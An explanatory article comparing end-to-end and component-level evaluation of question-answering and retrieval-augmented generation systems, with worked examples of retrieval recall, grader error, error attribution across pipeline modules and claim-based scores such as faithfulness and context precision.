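# Component-level and end-to-end evaluation of question-answering systems

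## Question-answering systems, their components and their scores

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. Most question-answering systems work in stages. One component interprets the question, another searches a collection of documents for evidence, another selects the useful passages, and the last produces the answer. End-to-end evaluation checks the system's answers, while component-level evaluation checks what each component passes to the next. The two can lead to quite different judgments of the same system.

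### One question through a pipeline

The most common design today is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step supplies passages to a language model, which then writes the answer. Companies use RAG for questions about material that the model never saw in training, such as their own policies. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for the employees of a large firm. One employee asks it, "How many days of parental leave are new employees entitled to?"

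Before anyone asks a question, the developer cuts the firm's documents into chunks, short stretches of text that the system can search one by one. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Answers can go missing at this stage. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) cut a collection of paragraphs into chunks of 80 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and discarded the short scraps left over. Of 500 test questions, 23 lost their answer in the process. With chunks of 140 tokens, only 3 did.

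When the question arrives, a rewriter rephrases it to suit the search, perhaps as "parental leave entitlement, new employees, number of days". The embedder turns this text into a list of numbers like those of the chunks. The retriever, the component that finds passages for a question, compares the lists and returns the k closest chunks. *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes this step formally. If f is the embedding model, q the question and d a chunk, one common measure of closeness is the inner product of f(q) and f(d), which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A reranker then reorders the k chunks by relevance to the question and passes on the best few. Finally, the generator, a language model, receives its instructions, the question and the remaining chunks, and writes the reply.

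Naveed and colleagues ran five open-source pipelines of this kind, using chunks of about 512 tokens and passing up to 64 candidates to the reranker and six chunks to the generator. The rewriter and reranker are optional, so only two pipelines had a rewriter and three had a reranker. The table gives each stage's input and output and the rule they used to count it as faulty.

| Stage | Receives | Returns | Faulty when |
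|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | the user's question | a rephrased question | it adds or drops a constraint, or changes the intent |
| Embedder | the question, rephrased or not | a list of numbers | the text it embeds differs from the question, for example in a misspelled name |
| Retriever | that list of numbers | a ranked set of chunks | no chunk holds information that the question needs |
| Reranker | the question and the chunks | a shorter, reordered set | it cuts needed information that the retriever had found |
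| Generator | the question and the remaining chunks | the answer | it makes unsupported claims, omits what the user asked for, wrongly refuses, fails to abstain, or answers another question |

Systems from around 2000 had the same stages of question analysis, passage retrieval and answer extraction, but implemented them differently. QALC, a French system of that period, parsed the grammar of the question and recognised named entities such as people and places. *How NLP Can Improve Question Answering* (Ferret, Grau and colleagues, 2002) explains that it then extracted the answer with syntactic patterns chosen according to the kind of information the question asked for. The answer was a piece of text from a document. QALC had no language model that could supply an answer from memory, a difference that matters a good deal for evaluation.

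Today's search agents also depart from the outline. The language model writes a query, receives the results, reasons about what is still missing and writes another query, often many times, before it answers. These systems still have a retriever and a generator, but the number and order of steps vary from question to question, and each search depends on how the model interpreted the previous results.

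### Black boxes and glass boxes

Public evaluation of these systems began in 1999, when TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference organised by the US standards institute NIST, opened a question-answering contest that scored only the systems' answers. The task in TREC's *Question Answering Track* was to answer 200 short factual questions. For each question, a system could return up to five ranked answers, each made up of a string of at most 50 or 250 bytes and a document identifier.

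Hurault-Plantet and Monceaux, who were part of the team that entered QALC in the contest, call this kind of test a black-box evaluation in *Cooperation between black box and glass box approaches* (2002). The evaluator gives the system questions and scores its answers. They found this attractive for comparing different systems, or one system before and after a change, but of little help in deciding what to change. For that they wanted a glass-box evaluation, in which the evaluator checks whether each module inside the system meets the goal its designers set for it. They thought both were needed, because after changing a module the team has to rerun the black-box test to see how the change affected the overall result.

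An evaluator who looks inside a system finds faults, which engineers distinguish from failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. They point out that many errors never reach the outside of the system.

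Work on question answering usually uses only two of the three terms. A fault is a component's output that is wrong for the input it received, and a failure is a wrong final answer. Naveed and colleagues give an example of each combination that causes trouble. In the parental leave case, the chatbot replies that the documents do not contain the information. The logs show that the retriever had delivered a chunk of the leave policy with the number of days in it, but the generator did not use it. The fault behind this failure is therefore in the generator, though a developer would naturally suspect the retriever first. In the other case, an employee asks what GDPR stands for and gets the right answer. The retriever had missed the section that defines the term, and the generator answered from its training. There is a fault but no failure, at least until someone asks about a company procedure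 that no model could have learned in training.

Deciding whether a component is at fault can take judgment even with the full logs. Suppose the rewriter adds a year that the user never mentioned, and the retriever returns chunks about that year. The chunks fit the rewritten question but not the user's original one. Naveed and colleagues judge the retriever and reranker against the original question, so they would mark the retriever as faulty too. This overlap occurred in only 4 of their 1,500 ordinary test runs, but the rule for assigning fault would matter more in a system with longer chains of steps.

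### The basic scores

The final-answer score is the share of questions whose final answer is correct, regardless of how the system reached it. The strictest common rule for deciding correctness is exact match, which gives an answer one if it is identical to a reference answer after some tidying of the text, and zero otherwise. For example, if the reference is "90 days", "90 days" scores one and "three months" scores zero. Exact match is easy to compute but clearly too harsh, so many evaluators add F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, or use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answer.

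Mean reciprocal rank suits systems that return a ranked list of answers, and TREC used it for its lists of five. The score for each question is one divided by the rank of the first correct answer, or zero if the list contains none, and the system's score is the average over all questions. If the correct answer is first for one question, fourth for another and missing for a third, the system's score is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or about 0.42. The same formula can score a retriever's list of passages, so it can be used in both component-level and end-to-end evaluation.

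Recall at k is a component score for the retriever. It is the share of the needed passages that appear among the top k passages retrieved. If a question needs four passages and two of them are in the top ten, recall at 10 is 0.5.

A score of 0.5 may not amount to half a success, because a multi-hop question needs two or more facts in combination, and half of them may be worth nothing. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) therefore reports two versions of the measure. "Coverage" is the ordinary share of needed passages found in the top k, so the example above scores 50%. "Perfect recall" gives credit only when every needed passage is in the top k, so the same example scores zero. On questions about company filings, the retriever with the best coverage found 73% of the needed passages in its top ten but the complete set for only 47% of the questions. Hit@k is a looser measure that gives credit for retrieving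 any relevant chunk. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity search returns at least one relevant chunk far more reliably than all the required ones, so a retriever can score well on Hit@k and still leave most multi-hop questions without adequate evidence.

The labels can also be incomplete. Filings and legal codes contain repeated material, so a retriever may return a passage that states the needed fact just as well as the one the test's makers marked. A naive scorer counts this as a miss. Cho and Lee therefore search the collection for equivalent passages and accept those as well.

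### One score, three unknowns

Sort the test questions into two piles, according to whether the retriever found the evidence. Let r be the share of questions in the pile with the evidence, a the accuracy on that pile, and b the accuracy on the other. Then

accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b

This relation follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any system and any definition of "found the evidence", provided that the evaluator uses the same definition throughout. *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same relation in terms of errors. A system that has the right document can still extract the wrong part of it (an extraction error) or give an answer that is not in it (a hallucination error), and a is the chance that it does neither. Without the right document, the system can be correct only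 by producing an answer that is not in the text but happens to be true. The paper calls this a "lucky guess", and b is its probability.

The generator may get some of these "lucky" answers right because it learned the fact in training or found it in a passage that nobody marked as relevant. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) gives both as reasons why accuracy fell markedly less than the amount of marked evidence left after processing. Chen and colleagues assume that a generator with the wrong passages never answers correctly, which sets b to zero and reduces the formula to r·a. They conclude that a system should search only when r·a exceeds the model's accuracy without retrieval. The simplification is convenient, but it removes the term that makes final scores hard to interpret.

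Systems X, Y and Z are invented, and each answers 60% of its questions correctly. The last three columns give the score each system would reach if one quantity changed and the other two stayed the same.

| System | r | a | b | Accuracy | With perfect search (r = 1) | With perfect reading (a = 1) | With no answers lacking evidence (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 60% | 90% | 66% | 54% |
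| Y | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 60% | 65% | 91.5% | 58.5% |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 60% | 80% | 70% | 40% |

X needs better search. Its generator answers well when it has the evidence, but the search finds that evidence too rarely, and a flawless generator would add only six points to the score. Y needs a better reader, since its retriever already succeeds nine times in ten. Z gets a third of its correct answers without the evidence. That may be harmless for questions about public facts, but if Z were used on private documents, where the model can't answer from memory, its score could drop to 40%.

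The final-answer score cannot distinguish these systems because it depends on three unknowns: the retrieval success rate (r), the accuracy when retrieval succeeds (a) and the accuracy when it fails (b). Measuring r still leaves a and b undetermined. If overall accuracy is 60% and r is 0.60, a could be 0.90 and b 0.15, or both could be 0.60. To calculate a and b, the evaluator has to record whether retrieval succeeded and whether the final answer was correct for each question.

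Something similar happens in real systems. Cho and Lee gave one generator, GPT-5 Mini, a set of questions on company filings and another on patents, and averaged the results over nine retrievers. The final scores were similar, at 55.9% on filings and 58.4% on patents, but the retrievers had found the complete evidence for only 42.5% of the filings questions, against 60.6% of the patent questions. Since a, the accuracy with complete evidence, cannot exceed one, at least 13.4 of the 55.9 points on filings must have come from questions with incomplete evidence. The accuracy on those questions, b, was therefore at least 23%. The model's memory probably accounts for much of this. Without any passages, the model answered 42.3% of the filings questions correctly and 25.0% of the patent questions. The generator also had more trouble reading patents. On questions it could not answer unaided, it was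 right 71% of the time when the evidence was complete, against 82% to 83% on filings and legal texts.

The quantity b describes the generator when it is given inadequate passages, which interfere with its answers, so the model's score without passages is not a valid substitute. Cho and Lee looked at questions that the model could answer without passages but for which the retriever had missed some of the evidence. The full system answered only around half of them correctly on the specialised collections, and fewer than one in ten on general Wikipedia questions.

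The last three columns of the table also assume that a and b stay fixed when r changes, which the identity does not imply. When Muthyam raised the number of retrieved chunks from two to five, the share of questions with a chunk from the right source rose from 72.6% to 83.4%, but exact match fell from 45.5% to 36.7%. If b was zero throughout, a must have dropped from about 63% to 44%. The generator was a small, older model and the longer prompts came close to its input limit, so a current model might well perform better.

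Evaluators have drawn three conclusions from this. Some hold that only the final-answer score should count, because users receive only the answer and a component can improve without helping them. Others want to score every component, with separate metrics for retrievers and generators, because a low r and a low a need different repairs. Still others hold that neither kind of score establishes the cause of a failure. They would look for the cause by changing one component's output, for instance by substituting a hand-corrected version (oracle substitution), and running the system again.

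## The case for scoring only the final answer

People who favour final-answer scoring think that when a component score and the final-answer score conflict on whether a system has improved, developers should go by the final-answer score. They don't usually object to developers looking inside the system as well. In *Analyses for Elucidating Current Question Answering Technology* (2001), Light, Mann, Riloff and Breck called the end-to-end task the most important evaluation of a complex system, and then analysed the system's parts. But evaluators of search agents typically treat them as black boxes and look only at their final scores, according to *TRACE* (2026), which proposes scoring an agent's steps as well.

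### Why the answer should decide

The employee who asks about parental leave wants the number of days, and a well-ordered list of chunks doesn't help if the chatbot then misreads them. Language researchers call a test intrinsic if it measures a component on its own subtask, and extrinsic if it measures the component's contribution to a complete application. *Retrieval-Enhanced Machine Learning* (2024) treats the performance of the whole system as what usually matters. An intrinsic score can then serve as an approximation that is easier to obtain, or measure something separate, such as the use of resources. On this view, a retriever's recall matters to the extent that it predicts better answers.

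That prediction can fail. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) calls it an open problem to find intrinsic measures that correlate with extrinsic ones. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) compared intrinsic tests of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, with the embeddings' usefulness in several applications. None of the tests correlated highly with success at tagging parts of speech, splitting sentences into phrases or recognising names, although a test of word similarity did somewhat better for machine translation. In question answering, Muthyam's retriever found the right source more often when it returned five chunks instead of two, but exact match fell, so a team that judged the system by the retriever's score alone would have chosen the worse version.

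How well a component works also depends on the components it is paired with. Suppose that retriever A returns ten passages and finds the evidence for 80% of questions, while retriever B returns three and finds it for 70%. When the evidence is found, a small generator answers correctly 60% of the time from ten passages and 85% of the time from three. A large generator answers correctly 85% of the time in both cases. Neither generator answers correctly without the evidence. These invented figures give the following final-answer scores.

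| | Small generator | Large generator |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever A | 48% | 68% |
| Retriever B | 59.5% | 59.5% |

Retriever A has the better component score, but it is the better choice only with the large generator, so ranking the retrievers by themselves cannot show which one to install. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly explains that an evaluation of an agent measures the language model together with its harness, the software that supplies its tools and runs its steps.

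Final-answer scoring also allows comparisons between systems that have no components in common. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve systems on one set of questions. Most joined a retriever to a reader, two were trained as a whole, and two were versions of InstructGPT, a language model that answered from memory. Recall at k is meaningless for a system without a retriever, but all twelve produced answers that could be scored. Kamalloo and colleagues also used old TREC questions to compare the language models with statistical systems from twenty years earlier.

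An evaluation that requires particular steps favours the designs its creator had in mind. Anthropic's engineers found that checking for a particular sequence of tool calls made their tests brittle, because agents regularly found valid routes that nobody had anticipated. They advise developers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex coding tasks. However, a score for the final answer alone does not show whether the winning system owes its lead to a better search engine or a better model. Researchers who want to compare only the models have to hold the retriever fixed, as *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does.

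The last argument is that scoring only the final answer takes less labeling work. For the parental leave question, a final-answer test needs one short reference, "90 days". To score the retriever, someone has to mark every passage that states the figure, including the near-duplicates that Cho and Lee had to search for, and may have to redo the work when the developer cuts the documents into different chunks. Labeling is harder still for a rewriter, which has many acceptable outputs, and nobody could mark all the useful pages on the open web.

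Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, say the single-answer format makes automated grading cheap, objective and scalable. The format saves money on labels, but difficult questions are still expensive to write and run. For their own benchmark, three reviewers tried to research each answer independently before anyone compared the results with the original answer.

### From TREC's assessors to BrowseComp

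At TREC, human assessors read the short strings that each system returned and judged whether they answered the question. *The TREC Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2001) reports that the best systems answered about 70% of the questions in the first contest and about 65% in the second. Voorhees still considered the second result a very significant improvement, because the organisers had replaced questions written for the contest with considerably harder ones from real users. Final-answer scores depend on the questions asked, so they are much more reliable for ranking systems within a contest than across contests.

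Assessors can't judge the answers from every later experiment, so researchers used answer keys. The key for a TREC question is a set of regular expressions, patterns that can each match several wordings of an answer. A program can instantly check a new system's answer against them.

Later benchmarks mostly used plain lists of acceptable answers. Before looking for an exact match, a program puts the answer in lower case and removes punctuation and articles. For F1, it counts the shared words. If the reference is "90 days" and the system answers "90 days of leave", two of the answer's four words match, so precision is 0.5. Both reference words appear, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. The same rule gives the wrong answer "80 days" a score of 0.5.

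BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies final-answer scoring to agents that search the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that human trainers wrote the benchmark's 1,266 questions to be hard to solve but to have short answers that are easy to verify. BrowseComp's makers also confirmed that the models of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent, could not solve them. An agent may have to read many pages to find a name, but a grader only needs to compare that name with the reference. A lucky guess is unlikely when the answer is obscure, so a correct answer is fairly good evidence of a successful search.

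*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp, turned this idea into rules for its question writers. Each question had to be hard to answer by direct search and easy to verify, with a single answer that would not change over time. Such questions lose their value if the answers become public. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, which could let an agent succeed without the intended search.

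Gupta and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and partner organisations, kept the principle of scoring only the final answer but dropped the restriction to single-answer questions. Many of DeepSearchQA's 900 prompts ask for a complete list, such as all the countries that satisfy several conditions on population, life expectancy and vaccination. The "strictly outcome-based" scoring uses the correctness and completeness of the submitted list and ignores the search that produced it. Gupta and colleagues chose this method partly because it "encourages architectural diversity".

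The method works less well for long research reports, which have no short reference answer. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) grades search questions in a fairly uniform way, by whether the answer matches the reference. For reports, it has to rate coverage, insight, adherence to instructions and readability separately, and also check facts and citations. Evaluators can still score only the finished report this way, but the grading is more complicated and takes more work.

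### Diagnosis without looking inside

Final answers contain more information than their average score. Suppose a DeepSearchQA prompt has ten correct items. An agent that submits only five of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. An agent that submits all ten along with ten wrong ones has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both have an F1 of about 0.67. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sort responses into categories. The first agent's answer is "partially correct", a typical result of stopping the search too early, and the second's is "correct with extraneous answers", which they treat as hedging. Without reading either agent's trace, the developer learns that the first should search longer and the second should be more selective.

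Breaking the score down by type of question can help in a similar way. System Z in the earlier table got a third of its correct answers from something other than retrieved evidence. If an evaluator wrote half the questions about public facts and half about a firm's private rules, the scores for the two halves would probably differ widely. The evaluator would then have good reason to suspect the search step. But private questions may also be harder to read or worse written, and the evaluator couldn't rule that out from the scores alone.

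The best way to test a change to a system is to run the old and new versions on the same questions. Suppose the old version answers 240 of 400 correctly and the new one 252, a gain of three percentage points. If each version had been tested on its own random sample of 400, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. With the same questions, the evaluator can look only at those where one version was right and the other wrong. If 20 questions went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, the developer can read the eight new errors, and the gain is unlikely to be chance. If the change had no real effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But the same gain could come from 120 improvements and 108 losses, and a split at least that uneven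 would occur by chance nearly half the time.

Anthropic recommends keeping a separate regression suite of tasks that the system already handles. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, so that a drop signals that a change has broken something. Hard tasks that the system usually fails belong in another suite, where there is room to improve.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Anthropic describes two measures of this: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do. A system that always answers the same half of the questions correctly and one that has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would both score 50% on a single run. Over three runs, the first would still have a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 50%, while the second would have 87.5% and 12.5%. The first system probably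 lacks some document or ability, whereas the second can find every answer but does so unreliably. Repeated runs can also expose bad tests. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

These methods narrow down the possible causes of a failure. They are less effective when two components could produce the same pattern, for example when the search and the generator both vary from run to run.

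### When the grader is wrong

All of this assumes that the grader can recognise a correct answer. Let p be the share of a system's answers that are truly correct, s the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and l the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured score = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)l

If the grader's error rates, s and l, are the same for two systems, the measured gap between the systems is the true gap multiplied by 1 − s − l. This makes the gap smaller but preserves the order of the systems, as long as s and l add up to less than one. If the error rates differ between systems, the order can change.

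String matching failed in this way when language models arrived. Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 questions from a popular benchmark and had two people judge the answers of twelve systems, with a third settling disagreements. The judges could use a search engine and did not know which system had written each answer. InstructGPT, prompted without examples, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. DPR, an older system that copied short answers from passages, scored 45.9% and 58.8%. Exact match therefore rejected about 82% of InstructGPT's correct answers but only 22% of DPR's. InstructGPT wrote full sentences, while the reference lists contained short phrases.

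InstructGPT with examples ranked first under human judgment, at 75.8%, though it was second from last under exact match. Across the twelve systems, the rank correlation between exact match and human judgment was only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found a milder version of the problem with five systems. String matching and human judgment produced different rankings on one set of questions but the same ranking on another.

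LLM judges did better even then, though they readily accepted wrong answers that were long and plausible. InstructGPT, as the judge, accepted 30 such answers from its own zero-shot version, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded in 2023 that nothing could replace human evaluation.

More recent judges agree with humans much more closely. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with two human annotators on 400 short answers, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Kappa was 0.97 between the judge and one annotator, 0.93 between the judge and the other, and 0.95 between the two annotators. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human labels on 90% to 93% of answers from four frontier models and ranked the models in the same order as the human labels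 did.

The annotators in the Gemini comparison checked answers against the dataset's references, so an incomplete reference could mislead both them and the judge, and their agreement would hide the error. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had annotators look up the facts instead. Measured against those annotators' labels, an LLM judge that saw only the references and gave a simple verdict rejected 19.8% of correct answers and accepted 2.7% of wrong ones. By the formula, a system with a true score of 60% would appear to score about 49%, and one with a true score of 80% about 65%. The better system would still lead if the judge's error rates were the same for both.

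The same strictness appears with legal questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that the raters accepted, often because they were right but not specific enough, and accepted only about 3% of those that the raters rejected.

FactForm, a grader built by Feng and colleagues, corrects part of this error. It accepts answers that match the references and checks the others against evidence found by searching with the question alone. A language model fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the entries into a score. FactForm's error on correct answers was 8.2%, less than half that of the simple judge, but its error on wrong answers rose to 7.3%. This is a good trade if incomplete references are the main problem, but less so if accepting a false answer would be dangerous.

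Component scoring also faces the difficulty of grading, since a person or model has to judge which passages are relevant and which steps are sound. But errors in grading the final answer can be very large and hard to notice from the score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic's engineers now don't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some of the transcripts, the step-by-step records that final-answer scoring doesn't examine.

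## The case for scoring each component

The main reason to score each component is to help developers. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) note in *RAGChecker* that users choosing between systems want a single number, while developers want the causes of errors, which usually lie in particular modules. Developers can find these causes by recording what each component received and returned, then counting each component's faults.

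### Charging each error to one module

Moldovan, Paşca and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Issues and Error Analysis in an Open-Domain Question Answering System*, traced the errors of their own system, which had ranked high in three TREC contests, to individual modules. In its basic form, the system was a chain of ten modules. Five processed the question, two retrieved and filtered passages, and three found, ranked and formulated the answers. The researchers ran the system on 1,460 TREC questions and a collection of about a million documents. They then read the internal traces of the errors and attributed each error to the earliest module that kept the system from finding the right answer.

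| Module | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| 1. Correcting the spelling of the question | 1.9% |
| 2. Parsing the question | 5.2% |
| 3. Deriving the expected type of answer | 36.4% |
| 4. Choosing keywords | 8.9% |
| 5. Expanding keywords with related words | 25.7% |
| 6. Retrieving passages | 1.6% |
| 7. Filtering passages | 1.6% |
| 8. Identifying candidate answers | 8.0% |
| 9. Ranking the candidates | 6.3% |
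| 10. Formulating the answer | 4.4% |

More than three quarters of the errors arose before the system had searched any documents. One question was "In what area of the world was the Six Day War fought?" Module 3 treated "area" as a quantity, as it is in a question about the area of a football field. The later modules therefore searched for and returned quantities, when the right answer was a place.

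Another question asked for the murder rate in Windsor, Ontario. The collection had a passage with the answer, but it used the word "homicides". Module 5 failed to add that word to the search, and the search engine returned only passages that contained all the keywords it was given. A tester who measured only the retriever's recall would have recorded a search failure, although the search engine had run the query correctly. This is why actual retrieval accounts for only 1.6% of the errors, while choosing and expanding the keywords for the query accounts for 34.6%.

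The earliest-module rule suits a serial chain because each module runs once and receives only what the previous modules pass on. Once the system has missed the homicide passage, no later module can recover it. The answer is lost at a definite point, and repairing any later module would not help with that question.

The full system also had three feedback loops, so it was not a simple chain. The first dropped a keyword and repeated the search if it returned too few passages, or added a keyword if it returned too many. The second tried related words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, if the system could not connect the question's words to the passages. The third expanded the keywords and repeated the search if a logic prover could not justify a candidate answer. Together the loops raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.421 to 0.572, and the WordNet loop contributed the most.

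Moldovan and colleagues say that feedback "complicates significantly the error analysis", and the Windsor question suggests why. Suppose module 5 omits "homicide" at first, but a feedback loop could let the system add it later. If the answer is still wrong, the cause could be the original omission, a loop that should have started but did not, or a poor choice of words on the second attempt. Each module may run several times and may depend on the results of later modules, so "earliest" no longer identifies a single module. Today's search agents mostly work in loops like these.

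Even in a serial chain, a module's share of the errors differs from its failure rate. When module 3 gets the answer type wrong, any error the ranking module would have made with the right type goes uncounted. Perfecting module 3 would therefore probably eliminate less than 36.4% of the errors.

Kwok (2008), in *Component Analysis of a Chinese Factoid Question-Answering System*, dealt with this by scoring each stage only on the questions that had survived the stages before it. Of 150 questions, 141 had an answer stated somewhere in the collection. Retrieval found a sentence containing the answer for 119 of these. Extraction, which picks out names, dates and other possible answers, kept the right one for 110 of the 119. Selection then chose correctly for 67 of the 110. The system's accuracy is the product of the three scores:

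119/141 × 110/119 × 67/110 = 0.84 × 0.92 × 0.61 ≈ 0.48

This is the earlier formula, r·a + (1 − r)·b, with the term a split into two stages and b set to zero. Setting b to zero is reasonable here because the system could only answer by copying from the text. Selection was the weakest stage, but it was also the hardest, because it required choosing one answer from about 120 candidates per question.

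Kwok then ran the same questions in English, with software translating them into Chinese. Correct answers fell from 67 to 41. People already knew that poor translation harms search, but the retrieval score fell only from 0.84 to 0.76, while the selection score fell from 0.61 to 0.43. The comparison was not quite fair to selection, because the translated run retrieved 80 sentences per question instead of 28 and so produced many more candidates. To check, Kwok gave the selection stage the original candidates with the translated questions. It chose correctly for 51 questions instead of 67, so translation harmed selection directly, which the final-answer scores alone would not have shown.

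### Swapping components between teams

A component that does well in one system may do badly in another, as with retrievers A and B in the earlier example. To address this, the ACLIA (Advanced Cross-lingual Information Access) contest let teams combine their components. It was part of NTCIR-7, a round of a Japanese evaluation series similar to TREC, and its results appeared in 2008. The organisers included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University who had already studied the modules of their own system, JAVELIN, by giving them hand-corrected inputs.

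The organisers defined common file formats for the data that passes between stages. Teams could submit their analyses of the questions, consisting of key terms and expected answer types, and the organisers released these to the retrieval teams. The retrieval teams returned ranked lists of documents in another common format, so answering teams could run their systems on documents that someone else's search engine had found. In one track, answering teams used only the top 50 documents for each question, and in another they could use up to 1,000.

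With this arrangement, the organisers could test a retriever by the answers that several answering systems produced from its results. A group with a good search engine could also take part without building the rest of a question-answering system. The drawback was the number of combinations to grade, since six retrieval runs and five answering systems, for example, would produce thirty sets of answers. Human assessors graded the main track, but for the combined runs the organisers relied on a program that compared the answers, character by character, with a list of reference facts.

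Shared formats also let researchers run many rival components on the same questions. *No One is Perfect* (Singh, Lytra and colleagues, 2019) compares 29 components for answering questions from DBpedia, a large database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. To answer a question about New York City's time zone, a system built from such components has to link "New York City" to the right entry, link "time zone" to the right relation, and build a formal query from the two. The researchers ran 3,253 questions through every component and sorted the results by 59 features of the questions, such as the number of words in a name.

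No component was best on every type of question. TagMe had the highest average score for linking names, with an F1 of 0.67, but another component did better on questions that referred to something indirectly, such as "Australian prime minister" instead of "prime minister of Australia". DBpedia Spotlight's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.36 when names were in lower case, as many people type them. A developer could fix this problem fairly easily but would be unlikely to notice it from an average score.

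Singh and colleagues also found questions that every available component for a task got wrong. All the name linkers failed on 210 questions, and all five relation linkers failed on 992, almost a third of the total. Both query builders failed on 1,492, even when given the correct names and relations. Swapping one existing component for another would not have helped with those questions, and someone would have had to build a better one.

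### Scoring claims instead of passages

The work of marking passages by hand was one argument for scoring only the final answer. Current tools largely avoid that work by using a language model to split a text into short claims and check whether another text supports each one.

The most widely used terms come from Ragas, a software package for evaluating RAG systems. Ragas' *Context Recall* page defines its score for the retriever as

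context recall = reference claims supported by the retrieved chunks / all claims in the reference answer

The reference answer stands in for a list of marked passages. Ru and colleagues use the same measure and call it "claim recall". The measure works only if the reference answer is complete, and a reference like "90 days" contains just one claim. Ru and colleagues had GPT-4 expand short reference answers in six of their ten subject areas.

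Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced the package's score for the generator:

faithfulness = claims in the system's answer supported by the retrieved chunks / all claims in the system's answer

This needs no reference answer at all, so a developer can compute it on live traffic.

Context precision measures how much of the retrieved material is useful, but it has two definitions. RAGChecker counts a chunk as relevant if it supports at least one reference claim, and divides the number of relevant chunks by k, the number retrieved. The definition on Ragas' *Context Precision* page also depends on the order of the chunks. For each relevant chunk, it calculates the share of chunks up to and including that one that are relevant, and then averages these shares.

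Suppose an employee asks the chatbot about the rules on parental leave. The reference answer makes four claims: new employees get 90 days, they receive full pay, they must apply eight weeks ahead, and they may split the leave into two periods. The retriever returns four chunks in this order:

1. The parental leave policy, which mentions the 90 days and the full pay.
2. A page on annual leave, which says that employees must apply for leave two weeks ahead.
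3. A list of office opening hours.
4. A page of common questions, which says that parents may split the leave into two periods.

The chatbot replies that new employees get 90 days on full pay, must apply two weeks ahead and need a doctor's signature.

| Claim in the reply | In the reference answer? | In the chunks? |
|---|---|---|
| New employees get 90 days | Yes | Yes |
| They receive full pay | Yes | Yes |
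| They must apply two weeks ahead | No | Yes, on the annual leave page |
| They need a doctor's signature | No | No |

These claims give the following scores. The last three come from RAGChecker.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context recall | 3 of the 4 reference claims are in the chunks | 0.75 |
| Context precision (RAGChecker) | 2 of the 4 chunks are relevant | 0.50 |
| Context precision (Ragas) | relevant chunks at ranks 1 and 4: (1/1 + 2/4)/2 | 0.75 |
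| Faithfulness | 3 of the 4 claims in the reply are in the chunks | 0.75 |
| Noise sensitivity | 1 of the 4 claims in the reply is wrong but in a chunk | 0.25 |
| Hallucination | 1 of the 4 claims in the reply is wrong and in no chunk | 0.25 |
| Context utilization | 2 of the 3 reference claims in the chunks appear in the reply | 0.67 |

The retriever missed only the eight-week rule. The generator wrongly applied the annual leave rule to parental leave, invented the doctor's signature, and left out that parents may split the leave. Scoring only the final answer would show just that the reply was wrong or partly wrong.

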